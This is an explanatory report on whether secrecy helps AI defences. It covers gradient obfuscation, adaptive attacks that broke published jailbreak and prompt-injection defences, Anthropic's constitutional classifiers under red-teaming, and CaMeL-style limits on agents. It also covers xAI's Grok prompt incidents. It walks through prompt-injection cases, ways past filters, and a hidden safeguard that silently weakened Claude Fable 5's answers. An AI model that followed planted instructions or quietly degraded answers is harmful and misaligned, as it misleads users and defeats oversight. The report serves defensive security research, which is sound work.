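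The researchers examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method withstood white-box attacks, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each paper set for the attacker. Four of the seven, tested on their own, left the model with 0% accuracy under attack.

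Adversarial training, the most successful defence in the group, classified only 47% of the attacked images correctly. It trains a model to classify altered images correctly and doesn't hide the gradient. Its designers had also run the checks that would have exposed a hidden gradient.

All nine designs were public, so the study did not test what happens when an owner keeps a defence secret. It showed that a defence can make its weakness hard for even its designers to detect, because they used the same gradient tools as attackers and took the tools' failure as a sign of strength.

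The study listed five warning signs to help designers notice the problem. One is that attackers who see less of the model succeed more often than those who see everything. This should not happen if both attack well, since the better-informed attackers could ignore their extra knowledge. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the list misses some cases and cannot prove a defence sound.

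### Matching the target

Attackers who plan a transfer attack must choose a stand-in model to develop it on. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines whether it helps these attackers to know if the target has any defence against altered images.

They ran nine published attacks on 181 models, using 18 as stand-ins and 163 as targets. The models classified images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rate, averaged over the nine attacks.

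| Target | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

In every row, attackers did more damage when the stand-in matched the target. The pattern did not hold for every attack. On ImageNet, the two weakest attacks did better against defended targets when they used an undefended stand-in. The strength of the stand-in's defence made no consistent difference, so attackers do not need to know which defence the target uses.

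Earlier tests of transfer attacks had used only undefended stand-in models. With these, the best attack raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 points. With a defended stand-in, the best attack raised it by 17.2 points. Designers who trusted the earlier tests had therefore overestimated their defences, much as they had in 2018.

### The price of announcing a choice

If attackers gain by matching the target, an owner might gain by hiding whether a model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues measured this gain by treating the situation as a game. The attacker chooses a stand-in and the owner chooses a target. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of images that the target gets wrong, including those it would get wrong without an attack. These are the payoffs on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks:

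| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended stand-in | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended stand-in | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose first that the owner announces whether the model is defended. If it is undefended, the attacker uses an undefended stand-in and gets 58.16. If it is defended, the attacker uses a defended stand-in and gets 36.41. The owner therefore does best to defend the model.

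If the choice is secret, the owner can do slightly better by making it at random. Let *q* be the probability that the target is undefended. The attacker can then expect:

- 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) with an undefended stand-in
- 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*) with a defended one

The attacker will use whichever stand-in gives more. As *q* rises, the first amount goes up and the second goes down, so the owner keeps the larger of the two as low as possible by making them equal:

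23.32*q* = 6.40(1 − *q*)

*q* = 6.40/29.72 ≈ 0.2153

The owner should therefore leave the model undefended 21.53% of the time, which holds the attacker to a score of 36.07% with either stand-in. The attacker should use an undefended stand-in 5.28% of the time. These odds form a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random and neither can gain by changing its odds. Keeping the choice secret instead of announcing it lowers the attacker's score by 0.34 percentage points, or 34 images in every 10,000.

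An owner might leave a model undefended because defences make models less accurate on ordinary images. With no attack, the undefended ImageNet models got 24.22% of images wrong and the defended ones 28.34%. If the payoffs counted only the errors that the attack adds, the owner would do better to defend the model whichever stand-in the attacker used. With an undefended stand-in, the attack would add 1.67 percentage points to the defended model's error rate, compared with 33.94 for the undefended model. With a defended stand-in, it would add 8.07 points, compared with 10.62. The owner would then lose nothing by announcing the defence. In this example, secrecy helps only because the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

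Pairing each of nine attacks with each of two image collections gives 18 such games. Announcing the choice left the owner worse off in 11 of them, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. Real attackers can also choose which attack to use. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, announcing made no difference on CIFAR-10 and left the owner 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

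These amounts are small compared with the value of the defence. In the VNI-FGSM game, an owner who openly left the model undefended would do 21.75 points worse than one who openly defended it, a difference more than 60 times the gain from hiding the defence.

Fenaux and colleagues see their result as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security, because a single yes-or-no fact was enough to help attackers. Details of the defence might help them more, but the experiment did not measure that. The game also cannot show any security benefit from openness, because nobody in it reports a flaw or improves a defence. An owner who announces the choice can therefore never do better than one who hides it.

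### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

In the public version of the game, the owner has to announce a definite choice. The owner could instead publish the odds, 21.53% undefended and 78.47% defended, and hide only the result of each draw. Publishing the odds leaves the owner no worse off than keeping them secret, according to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An attacker who knows the odds still expects 36.07 from either stand-in, so knowing them does not help the attacker choose between the two.

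In Kerckhoffs's terms, the odds are part of the design and the draw is the key. Like a good key, the draw is random, short and easy to replace. The owner can therefore disclose the policy and still get the full benefit of secrecy.

The owner does have to replace the key before an attacker can work it out. Suppose the owner draws once and then runs the chosen model for a year. If that model behaves like the average in the table, an attacker with an undefended stand-in will see errors on 58% of altered images if the owner's model is undefended and on 30% if it is defended. About 30 attempts would reveal which it is, with roughly 95% reliability. Swire's point about repeated probing applies here, since each attempt takes little effort and reveals some information.

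Making a new draw for every image would solve this problem, because attackers could then learn only the odds from past results, and the odds are already public. But the owner would have to run two models side by side and stop attackers from resubmitting the same image until they got a favourable draw, which is a lot of work to save a third of a percentage point. Fenaux and colleagues suspect the saving would be larger for an owner who could choose among several defences with different weaknesses, but they did not test this.

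### Twelve defences for language models

Many designers of language-model defences have repeated the testing mistakes of the image researchers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the designers had usually tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search program not adjusted to the defence.

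Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used targeted attacks instead. Following Kerckhoffs, they assumed that attackers know how a defence works. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power. Their attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Two of the defences rearrange or mark the text in the prompt so that the model keeps to the user's task. As few as 1% of attacks from a standard list got past them, but more than 95% of targeted attacks did. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the targeted ones 96%. Targeted attacks also got past the most resistant of four separate filters 71% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while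 the human attackers, taken together, succeeded on every task.

The jump from near zero to over 90% shows how much a designer can miss by using a weak test. It does not measure the value of secrecy, because most of these designs were already public when their creators reported the low figures. Some of the individual results do provide evidence about secrecy, however.

One of the four filters, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary, while the designs of the other three are public. The automated attack got past Model Armor and two of the public filters more than 90% of the time each. Keeping the design secret gave no visible advantage, but the test let the attack program see the filter's confidence score for each attempt, which a company could withhold.

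MELON, a defence against prompt injection, relies on a secret. It runs the model a second time with a hidden request in place of the user's. If the model repeats any action from the first run, that action probably came from planted instructions, so MELON raises an alarm. Attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time when they used no knowledge of this design, and 95% when they used full knowledge of it.

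Keeping MELON's design secret had some value as an additional protection but was clearly inadequate as the only defence. MELON stopped 24% of attacks while its design was unknown and only 5% once it was known. This was one defence on one model, so the difference may not be the same elsewhere. MELON's designers have also published it, so an organisation that uses it can hide only the fact that it does.

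Another defence, Data Sentinel, has a model repeat a secret string while reading untrusted text, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of interference. The string is closer to a cryptographic key, because the owner can change it at any time. The attackers beat this defence in every trial without needing the string, so keeping it secret did not protect the system.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken. They did not measure how much effort this would take an ordinary attacker, so their results provide little evidence about how long a defence would delay one. They still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and they urge designers to release defences in a form that others can easily try to break.

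### A published defence, tested in public

Anthropic has done some of this with its constitutional classifiers, filters that screen conversations with its Claude models. They mainly block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of what the filters should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what they should block, such as recipes for mustard gas. It then trains the filters on many examples of both kinds, which Claude helps to write.

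Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's filtering method, which Anthropic invited the public to attack. Anthropic makes the filters from its own models and keeps their weights secret, so attackers knew the design but could not examine the finished filter.

Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. The table combines the results from 2025 with those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers. A serious flaw here means a method that got answers to more than five of eight questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

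| Version | Testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| Original design, later tests | 695,000 attempts | 13 serious flaws, including four universal jailbreaks |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 attempts | Two serious flaws, including one universal jailbreak |
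| Cheaper two-stage filter | 569,000 attempts | Five serious flaws, no universal jailbreak |
| January 2026 version | 198,000 attempts, 1,736 hours | One serious flaw, no universal jailbreak |

The prototype did well partly because it refused too many requests, including harmless ones. Later versions had to be stricter about attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. The January 2026 version refused 0.05% of ordinary requests and increased computation by about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The first version released for public testing had increased it by almost 24%.

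Outside testing contributed to these improvements. Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the filter after further tests exposed two types of attack that the original missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that government testers also found a universal jailbreak, which led the company to do more than simply patch it. Anthropic also offers rewards specifically for universal jailbreaks that get past these filters, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

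The progress is less certain than the table suggests. If the January 2026 version had been no better than the original, testers would have found about 3.7 serious flaws on average in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, there would have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Rewards and questions also changed between rounds. Nobody in the reward scheme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the scheme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

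In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that beat constitutional classifiers. The institute told the developers before publishing and left out some details.

Getting past the filters can also make the model less useful to an attacker. Two attacks that worked on the original design reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues find this difference worrying because it suggests someone could develop an attack that harms the model's abilities less.

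Anthropic also protected Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, with classifiers, though it does not call these constitutional. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Days after the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a narrow way around the safeguards, and restricted foreign access to the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

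Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the Amazon bypass method more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless coding requests. Weaker models could find the same software flaws that the method had revealed, so it gave attackers little extra help. At the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

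Constitutional classifiers have lasted much better than the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, even though Anthropic published the method, so a defence does not need a secret design to be hard to beat. Nobody has tested the same filters with a secret design, so it is unclear whether publication made them stronger. Anthropic also spent far more on testing than most academic designers can, and its attackers could not see inside the filters. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results but also published the failures.

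### Secrecy as a delay

Even the best defences for language models delay attackers but are not certain to stop them. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found a way past every system it examined. The time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The figures do not show how much of that time, if any, was due to secrecy.

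Extra time helps only if someone uses it, as with the staged release of GPT-2. Anthropic points out that its public demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the demonstration, whereas in normal use it could look for people who repeatedly set them off, investigate those people and update its defences. An owner can therefore slow attackers by withholding feedback, while still publishing the design for experts to criticise.

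Anthropic took this further with Fable 5. When the model's safeguards detected certain requests about developing advanced AI, they weakened its answers without telling the user, but for requests about cybersecurity and biology they openly switched to a weaker model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly disclosed that the hidden safeguard existed, in a 319-page document about the model, and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

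In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's reasons for hiding a safeguard, which are a clear argument for secrecy as a means of delay. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so it affects fewer people by mistake and the company can release the model sooner.

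Researchers and developers objected that they could no longer tell whether an answer was the model's best attempt. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Giving up the secrecy did have a drawback, as Anthropic warned that harmless requests might now trigger the safeguard more often.

Keeping the safeguard hidden would have harmed security as well as trust. Secrecy slows attackers, but people who don't know that a safeguard has weakened their answer can't report the mistake, so the developer loses a way to learn where the safeguard goes wrong.

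The city with the grant programme would face this choice with its filter. If it tells applicants that the filter flagged their forms, the applicant who plants instructions learns which wordings to avoid. If it says nothing, an honest applicant whose project description looks like an instruction may lose a grant without knowing why, and the city may never discover the error. It could instead send every flagged form to a staff member, who could correct mistakes without revealing what set off the filter.

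## Built-in limits compared with defences against particular attacks

Filters and safety training protect a system by recognising attacks, so they work only if the next attack looks enough like the ones their designers prepared for. Designers of structural protections assume that some attacks will fool the model, so they limit what the rest of the system lets it do. Banks use both approaches when they train cashiers to spot forged signatures and also prevent any cashier from opening the vault alone.

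Prompt injection is a good test case because researchers have built both kinds of defence against it and tested them on the same tasks. It is most dangerous in agents, which are models that can use tools to do things like send email or pay bills. An agent that obeys a planted instruction can hand over a private document or pay a stranger.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Prompt injection works because instructions and outside text reach the model joined together. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A vulnerable website builds its database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers solved this by sending the command first and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to store or look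 up.

The solution works because SQL has a strict grammar that separates commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary language has no such grammar. "Please send the file to Anna" may be an order to the agent or a line in an email that the agent has to summarise. Developers can train a model to give outside text less weight, but the paper cites research in which neither training nor prompting reliably separated commands from other text. Attackers can exploit the remaining weakness by trying repeatedly. In results Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, planted instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

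### How CaMeL handles a request

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. Like the remedy for SQL injection, it fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern, which divides the work between two models. The privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but receives only the user's request. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools.

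Willison (2025) explains the system in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with requests much like this one. A grants officer at city hall tells an agent, "Send Maria the draft budget. Her address is in her last email." Maria's email quotes a message from a stranger, who has planted two instructions in it, one to forward the officer's whole inbox to him and one to use his address instead of Maria's.

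1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program: open Maria's last email, get her address from it, fetch the draft budget and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI in it, runs the program. It opens the email and labels the text as coming from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return an address. The planted text fools it, so it returns the stranger's.
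4. The interpreter stores this address without showing it to the privileged model. It also copies the email's label onto the address, because the address came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its rule for outgoing email, which allows only trusted recipients. The stranger's address came from outside and is not among the officer's contacts, so the interpreter refuses to send the budget or asks the officer to approve the address.

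The order to forward the inbox fails at step 3, because the quarantined model has no tools and the program contains no forwarding step. The false address gets as far as step 5. Without the labels and the rule, the budget would have gone to the stranger. CaMeL's designers found this weakness in the original dual LLM pattern.

The interpreter does not judge whether the text looks suspicious, so rewording the planted text does not help the attacker. But the same rule can block honest requests. It would also stop Maria's real address if the officer had never written to her before. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the labels can reduce this problem because they also record who may read each piece of data. A rule could let the budget go to anyone who already has permission to read it, leaving the officer with fewer messages to approve.

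### Security and usefulness in tests

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test for such defences, with a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel agency. It gives the agent 97 tasks, such as paying a bill. The researchers paired these with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, and hid the matching instructions in material the agent would read, which produced 629 attack cases. Ordinary code then checks the mailboxes and accounts to see whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might fool it too.

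Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the models had to read and write almost three times as much text, which makes the agent more expensive to run.

Later tests confirmed the protection but found a much larger loss of usefulness. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. This figure may understate CaMeL's usefulness, because the researchers were comparing it with their own rival system and used an adapted version of its code.

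A fixed plan is a bigger handicap when the agent learns what to do only as it goes along. For example, a shop may ask for a code that it has just emailed to the customer. Only six of AgentDojo's tasks require this kind of replanning, so *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides 60 tasks that all do. An undefended agent running GPT-4o solved 53% of them, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded on any of the four models in the main comparison, but the agents completed none of the tasks.

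Filters did badly on these tasks too. The tasks include helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in. A filter called ProtectAI blocked so much that agents solved at most 2% of the tasks. Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injections, solved 55%, but 9% of attacks on it succeeded, and these were standard attacks not tailored to the model.

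CaMeL reduces usefulness less when the model plans better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on five models in systems where several agents share the work. On industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They left out the rules on data flow, so a full version might lower the success rate further.

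In the same study, the strongest models resisted most of AgentDojo's planted instructions without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, compared with 36% against the older GPT-4.1. AgentDojo's fixed attacks can therefore no longer show much benefit from CaMeL on the best models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these results don't show the models are immune, since attacks tailored to the target have had some success against every frontier model in a large test.

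*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared filters and built-in limits under the same targeted attack. A program rewrote each planted instruction up to six times, using only whether the last version had worked and no information about which defence was in place. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, the filter PIGuard had stopped all of the standard attacks, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. The success rate of attacks on DRIFT, whose limits partly depend on a language model's judgement, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

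The gap was widest when the user gave a vague order, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list". Rewritten attacks then succeeded about half the time against three filters on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker can write the planted instruction as an ordinary list item, so the filter has nothing unusual to detect. Three systems with built-in limits (DRIFT, Progent and ROPE) kept the success rate at or below 11% for both vague and precise orders. When the order was vague, DRIFT and Progent often gave the agent only tools for reading, so it could not carry out the planted item. This restriction also stops an agent from doing legitimate items on the list.

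### Simpler patterns

Developers can use parts of CaMeL's approach without building an interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | Limit on the agent | What an attacker may still manage |
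|---|---|---|
| Action selector | It picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A wrong choice from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | It lists its actions before it reads outside text | False content in a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
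| Dual LLM | The model that reads outside text has no tools | A false value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | It writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | False content in a planned email |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | A poor choice of action before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest map-reduce for screening job applications, a task much like the city's ranking of grant forms. A separate copy of the model could read each form and return only a score from 0 to 100, and ordinary code could then sort the scores. A planted instruction could no longer lower a rival's score, reveal another applicant's details or send an email.

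It could still raise the score of the form that contains it, which is all the applicant wanted. To reduce this risk, the city could take each applicant's record of finished projects from its own files and have ordinary code score it. The model would still have to judge the project description, so the city would also need a filter or a staff member to check the top of the list.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it can process untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions.

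In Meta's example, a spam message tells an agent that manages a user's email to collect the user's private emails and send them to an attacker. The attack fails if the agent reads only messages from trusted senders, has no access to private emails, or can send messages only to trusted recipients. The developer can choose the restriction that will inconvenience the user least.

The rule is easy to apply, but its result depends on what the developer counts as sensitive. Staff must approve the ranking list if the city treats it as a sensitive system, because the model then has all three properties. If the city considers the list harmless, the model may change it unsupervised, and an attacker can still use a planted instruction to control who gets the money.

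By August 2026, OpenAI was also advising companies to limit what agents can do. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login does not show which actions an agent is authorised to take, and advises security teams to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds. Developers can add some limits to existing products. Progent, for instance, can check an agent's tool calls from outside without changing the agent. But Meta's examples are hypothetical, and advice from developers is weaker evidence than measurements from products in use.

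In laboratory tests, the quality of the rules matters a great deal. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four sets of rules against 33 variants of harmful actions. A list of permitted tools let 27 through, because an attacker can misuse a permitted tool. Simple checks on details such as recipients and file names let through 18, and more careful checks let through six. Rules that allowed only the actions needed for the current task let through one.

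They also tested the strictest rules on two small open-weight models, using fixed attacks. The rules let through 1.3% of attacks on the smaller model and 7.7% on the larger one. A filter combined with markings around outside text let through 12% on the smaller model and none on the larger one. Built-in limits are therefore not always better against familiar attacks, and their main advantage is against new ones.

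### What gets past built-in limits

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees of CaMeL and similar systems depend on rules fixed in advance, and asks where these rules should come from. Willison doubts that ordinary users can write good ones, and expects people who are constantly asked for approval to start agreeing to everything.

Progent has a language model write its rules, which saves work but gives attackers a model to fool. Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this by disguising harmful actions as necessary steps. Standard attacks succeeded 26% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the disguised attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time. The disguise may have made the instructions less persuasive to the agent, so the result is only weak evidence that Progent resists targeted attacks. The agent, a small open-weight model, also completed fewer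 tasks under attack with Progent (27%) than without it (45%).

CaMeL checks its rules one action at a time, so a long task may reach its last step before CaMeL detects that it needed someone's permission. It also has no natural way to require a later action, such as the agent eventually closing every incident it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues address both problems by checking the whole program before it runs. When a program breaks a rule, their system sends the reason to the privileged model and prompts it for a new program.

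An attacker can also do harm through actions that the rules allow. In the budget example, the stranger could leave Maria's address unchanged but plant a false figure, which the agent would then copy into a permitted email to Maria.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. The privileged model has no access to the screen, so its program needs a branch for everything that might appear there. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. Attackers cannot add a branch, but they can cause the model that reads the screen to choose the wrong one, for instance with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice.

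With this design, frontier models kept at most 57% of their performance, although some smaller models improved. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding a strong separate planner raised a 7-billion-weight model's success rate by 8.6 points, but a 32-billion-weight model's by only 2.5. A stronger model can find good solutions by reacting to the screen, and a plan written in advance may rule those solutions out.

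Protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL's separation of planning from reading. One agent collected text from a database, and a second put a summary of it into a request to the third. The third agent trusted the whole request, including a planted instruction that had survived in the summary, and emailed private data to an attacker. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels stopped every attack in their tests.

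CaMeL's designers found that it can also leak information indirectly. If a secret affects how a program behaves, for example whether it stops with an error, an attacker who can observe that behaviour learns something about the secret without receiving it.

Limits on actions do not help when the harm is in the answer itself. CaMeL is not designed to stop planted text from producing a misleading summary. It also does not stop a jailbreak that asks for dangerous information, because it treats the user's request as trusted and the model can answer without using a tool. To prevent this, developers have to rely on safety training and filters, or on leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which is a built-in limit on what the model knows.

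### Publishing the rules and combining the defences

Knowing how a filter works helps attackers avoid it, although some of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded without that knowledge. An attacker who reads the city's rule for outgoing email learns that new addresses need approval and may plant false figures instead, but knowing the rule does not help the attacker make the interpreter skip it. Foerster and colleagues assume that attackers can roughly predict the privileged model's program, but the attackers still cannot add a step to it.

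Publishing the rules does more damage if they contain mistakes. If the simple checks that let through 18 of 33 harmful actions were published, an attacker could find many gaps in them, although honest readers could find and report the same gaps. Built-in limits otherwise fit Kerckhoffs's principle well. The design can be public as long as the officer's password stays secret, because any request made with the password counts as hers.

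Developers combine the two approaches because filters can stop attacks that the rules permit, and the rules limit the damage when a filter misses an attack. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding a filter and markings to the strictest rules reduced the success rate of single attacks from 4% to 0.3%, but also lowered ordinary task success by 4.5 points. An attacker with complete control of the model succeeded in 23% of cases with or without the filter, but only through minor actions such as writing a false report.

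Human approval also works better when fixed rules apply first. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests. An attacker who controls the agent can keep asking, and the chance that the reviewer approves at least one of 20 harmful requests is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). In the simulation, approval without fixed rules failed every time against such an attacker. When the rules blocked the most harmful actions first, and staff reviewed what the agent did after it read outside text, average harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. These figures depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave, but a person who sees only a few doubtful requests can examine them properly, and a cap on requests prevents an attacker from wearing that person down.

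Built-in limits can be made public but must be protected from tampering. CaMeL treats the system prompt and the rules as trustworthy, so it does not defend against an official with permission to edit them.

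## Finding hidden manipulation from outside

When the people who build, supply or run a system manipulate it, everyone else has to find the change from outside. Several incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, tested whether published prompts let outsiders do this.

### What publishing Grok's prompts achieved

In February 2025, several users reading Grok's publicly available system prompt noticed a new line instructing Grok to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it after users pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025). Igor Babuschkin, the company's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said he was glad xAI kept its prompts open.

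In May, users noticed Grok bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI later said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation early on 14 May to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or explain how the review had failed. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for the February incident.

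The company then began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July, when an update that was live for 16 hours led Grok to post antisemitic replies, praise Hitler and at one point call itself "MechaHitler". xAI had made the prompt public after the May incident, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company blamed a change to other code, which had brought back old instructions. These encouraged Grok to offend "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the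 post it was answering, so it repeated the extremism in users' posts.

Publication did let outsiders follow the repairs. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces some of the changes from the public history. On 9 July, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Three days later, it added a line allowing such claims again.

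But this history leaves out part of the cause. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed, does not appear in the published history. xAI updated the public copy by hand. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically, which would prevent lapses, but outsiders would still have to trust the people who control the copying. Outsiders can learn about a system from a published prompt only if they can confirm that it is the one in use.

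Asking the chatbot is not a reliable way to confirm this. One user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to show its prompt, though Willison later added that this might be a display fault. Another user did get a prompt out of it, but outsiders could not tell whether it was Heavy's own prompt or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search. One product can also run on many prompts. 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for a range of personas, including one told to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world.

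Even a complete set of genuine prompts would not reveal a bias that comes from training. Also that July, when users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a topic, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and matched its answer to that. According to Willison, xAI attributed this to the model's reasoning and added a line to the prompt telling it to rely on independent analysis.

Outsiders can sometimes find a hidden practice without any disclosure. In July 2026, a security researcher known as Cereblab recorded the data that Grok Build, xAI's programming tool, sent from a test computer. The request to the model was about 192 kilobytes, but the tool also uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of the user's project, according to *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. The documentation did not mention the upload, and switching off the model-improvement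 setting did not stop it. Hours after Cereblab published the findings, xAI ended the uploads by changing a setting on its servers. There was no evidence that xAI had misused the code. Outsiders can use this method to record data that leaves the user's computer, but not what happens on the company's servers.

### What users want to see

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts after showing them real examples from Anthropic and xAI. Of these, 89% favored some transparency, though only 27% wanted the full prompt and 23% preferred a summary. But 73% also called the security risks of publication a valid concern, and 57% said the same of the risk of misuse. Nine in ten respondents used AI at least weekly, so the results may not reflect the views of the wider public.

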